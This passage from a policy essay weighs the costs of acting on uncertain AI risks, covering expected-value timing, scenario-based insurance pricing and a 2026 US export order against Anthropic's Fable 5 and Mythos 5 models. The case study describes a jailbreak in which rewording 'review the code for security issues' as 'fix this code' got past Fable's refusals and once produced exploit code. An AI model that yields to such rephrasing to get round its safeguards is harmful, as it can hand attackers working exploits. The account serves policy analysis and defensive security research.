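The basic rule also compares acting now with never acting, when the choice is often between acting now and acting later. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a threat is real, and a real threat has a 10 percent chance of causing the $10 billion loss this year. The overall chance of the loss is 3 percent, so spending $200 million to prevent it now has an expected net benefit of $100 million. But suppose a cheap test could show in a month whether the threat is real. If it is, the government can still spend the $200 million and prevent eleven twelfths of the expected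 loss, or about $917 million. Since there is only a 30 percent chance of needing to spend the money, waiting has an expected net benefit of about $215 million, more than twice that of acting at once.

Acting now becomes the better choice if the defence takes a long time to put in place. If a month's delay left only half of the loss preventable, waiting would be worth $90 million, slightly less than acting now. So the right response to weak evidence depends on how soon better evidence will arrive and how much protection would be lost by waiting for it.

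In a 2025 paper on evidence-based AI policy, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggested easing the dilemma with early rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, test them and report incidents. These rules impose a small burden compared with a ban, and they are useful even if the threat turns out to be small.

### Pricing events that have never happened

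The rule doesn't help if nobody has thought of the event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main problem with AI risk. Analysts can't put a probability on a disaster they haven't imagined, and they tend to assume that the worst future event will resemble the worst past one.

They use American terrorism insurance as their model. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified 100 pounds of TNT, a quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Although no such attack had happened, these details allowed each insurer to look up which buildings it covered and calculate the damage.

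Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of disasters, including their causes and what might stop them. A separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the two teams would then repeat the process. The separation is important because a story feels more probable as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable. A writer who also set the odds would be tempted to overestimate the likelihood of their own story.

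The calculation is similar to the one used in ordinary insurance. If underwriters expect one kind of event every 50 years, with an average loss of $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If the writers then describe another kind of event that nobody had considered, and the underwriters expect it every 200 years with an average loss of $20 billion, the total rises to $300 million a year. An analyst who relied only on the historical record would have entered zero for both.

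This would help most with large but limited losses, such as a long blackout. It would lower the estimates for implausible scenarios and add new events, so it could reduce both alarm and complacency. Carpenter and colleagues admit that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty. Underwriters would still have to guess the odds of something unprecedented, and no insurance premium can represent extinction. But the process would at least give a probability for Jeremie Harris's blackout scenario, which doesn't have one.

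### The restriction of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to stop foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

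Officials and journalists have given three reasons for the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter, cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials feared a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, but it was unclear which group or how.

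The government published no evidence for any of these. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, applied it to all foreign nationals, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

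Of the reasons given, outsiders could examine only the jailbreak. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that researchers at Amazon found Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They used open-source code with known flaws and others planted on purpose. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor described, that a defender and an attacker can make exactly the same request.

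Anthropic said that when it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

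The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials had imposed the control "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. A senior official called it "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the company had received 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who ridiculed the order, wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked.

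Four members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick what facts the order was based on and whether other models had the same capability. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

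Under the cost rule, whether the order was justified depends on the reason for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the order cost $200 million and the feared attack would cost $10 billion. If attackers could get the same help from other models, withdrawing Fable might remove a twentieth of the danger, and the order would make sense only if the chance of an attack was at least 40 percent. If a foreign intelligence service was using Mythos 5 for tasks no other model could do, cutting it off might remove half of the danger, and a 4 percent chance would be enough. On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction to the jailbreak. It could have been a reasonable response to foreign spies, but the government has given outsiders no way to judge.

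Officials could also have waited a day or two to compare Fable with older models. Anthropic runs both Fable and Mythos on computers it controls or rents and can cut off access at any time, so the delay would have reduced protection against the jailbreak only slightly. Anthropic said it had already made such a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the day of the order. Waiting would have been riskier if a hostile group was using Mythos at that moment.

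The Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, and it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said this was because Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, according to the Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models. It trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

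Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. The public lost access to Fable for about 18 days, as did security teams that were using it to find flaws in their own systems. The letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed, argued that attackers would keep using whatever models they could get.

Some of the harm from the order may last, even though the government reversed it within three weeks. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they do not cooperate before a release. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear such an order may completely remove their models' ability to find software flaws, even though defenders already rely on it.
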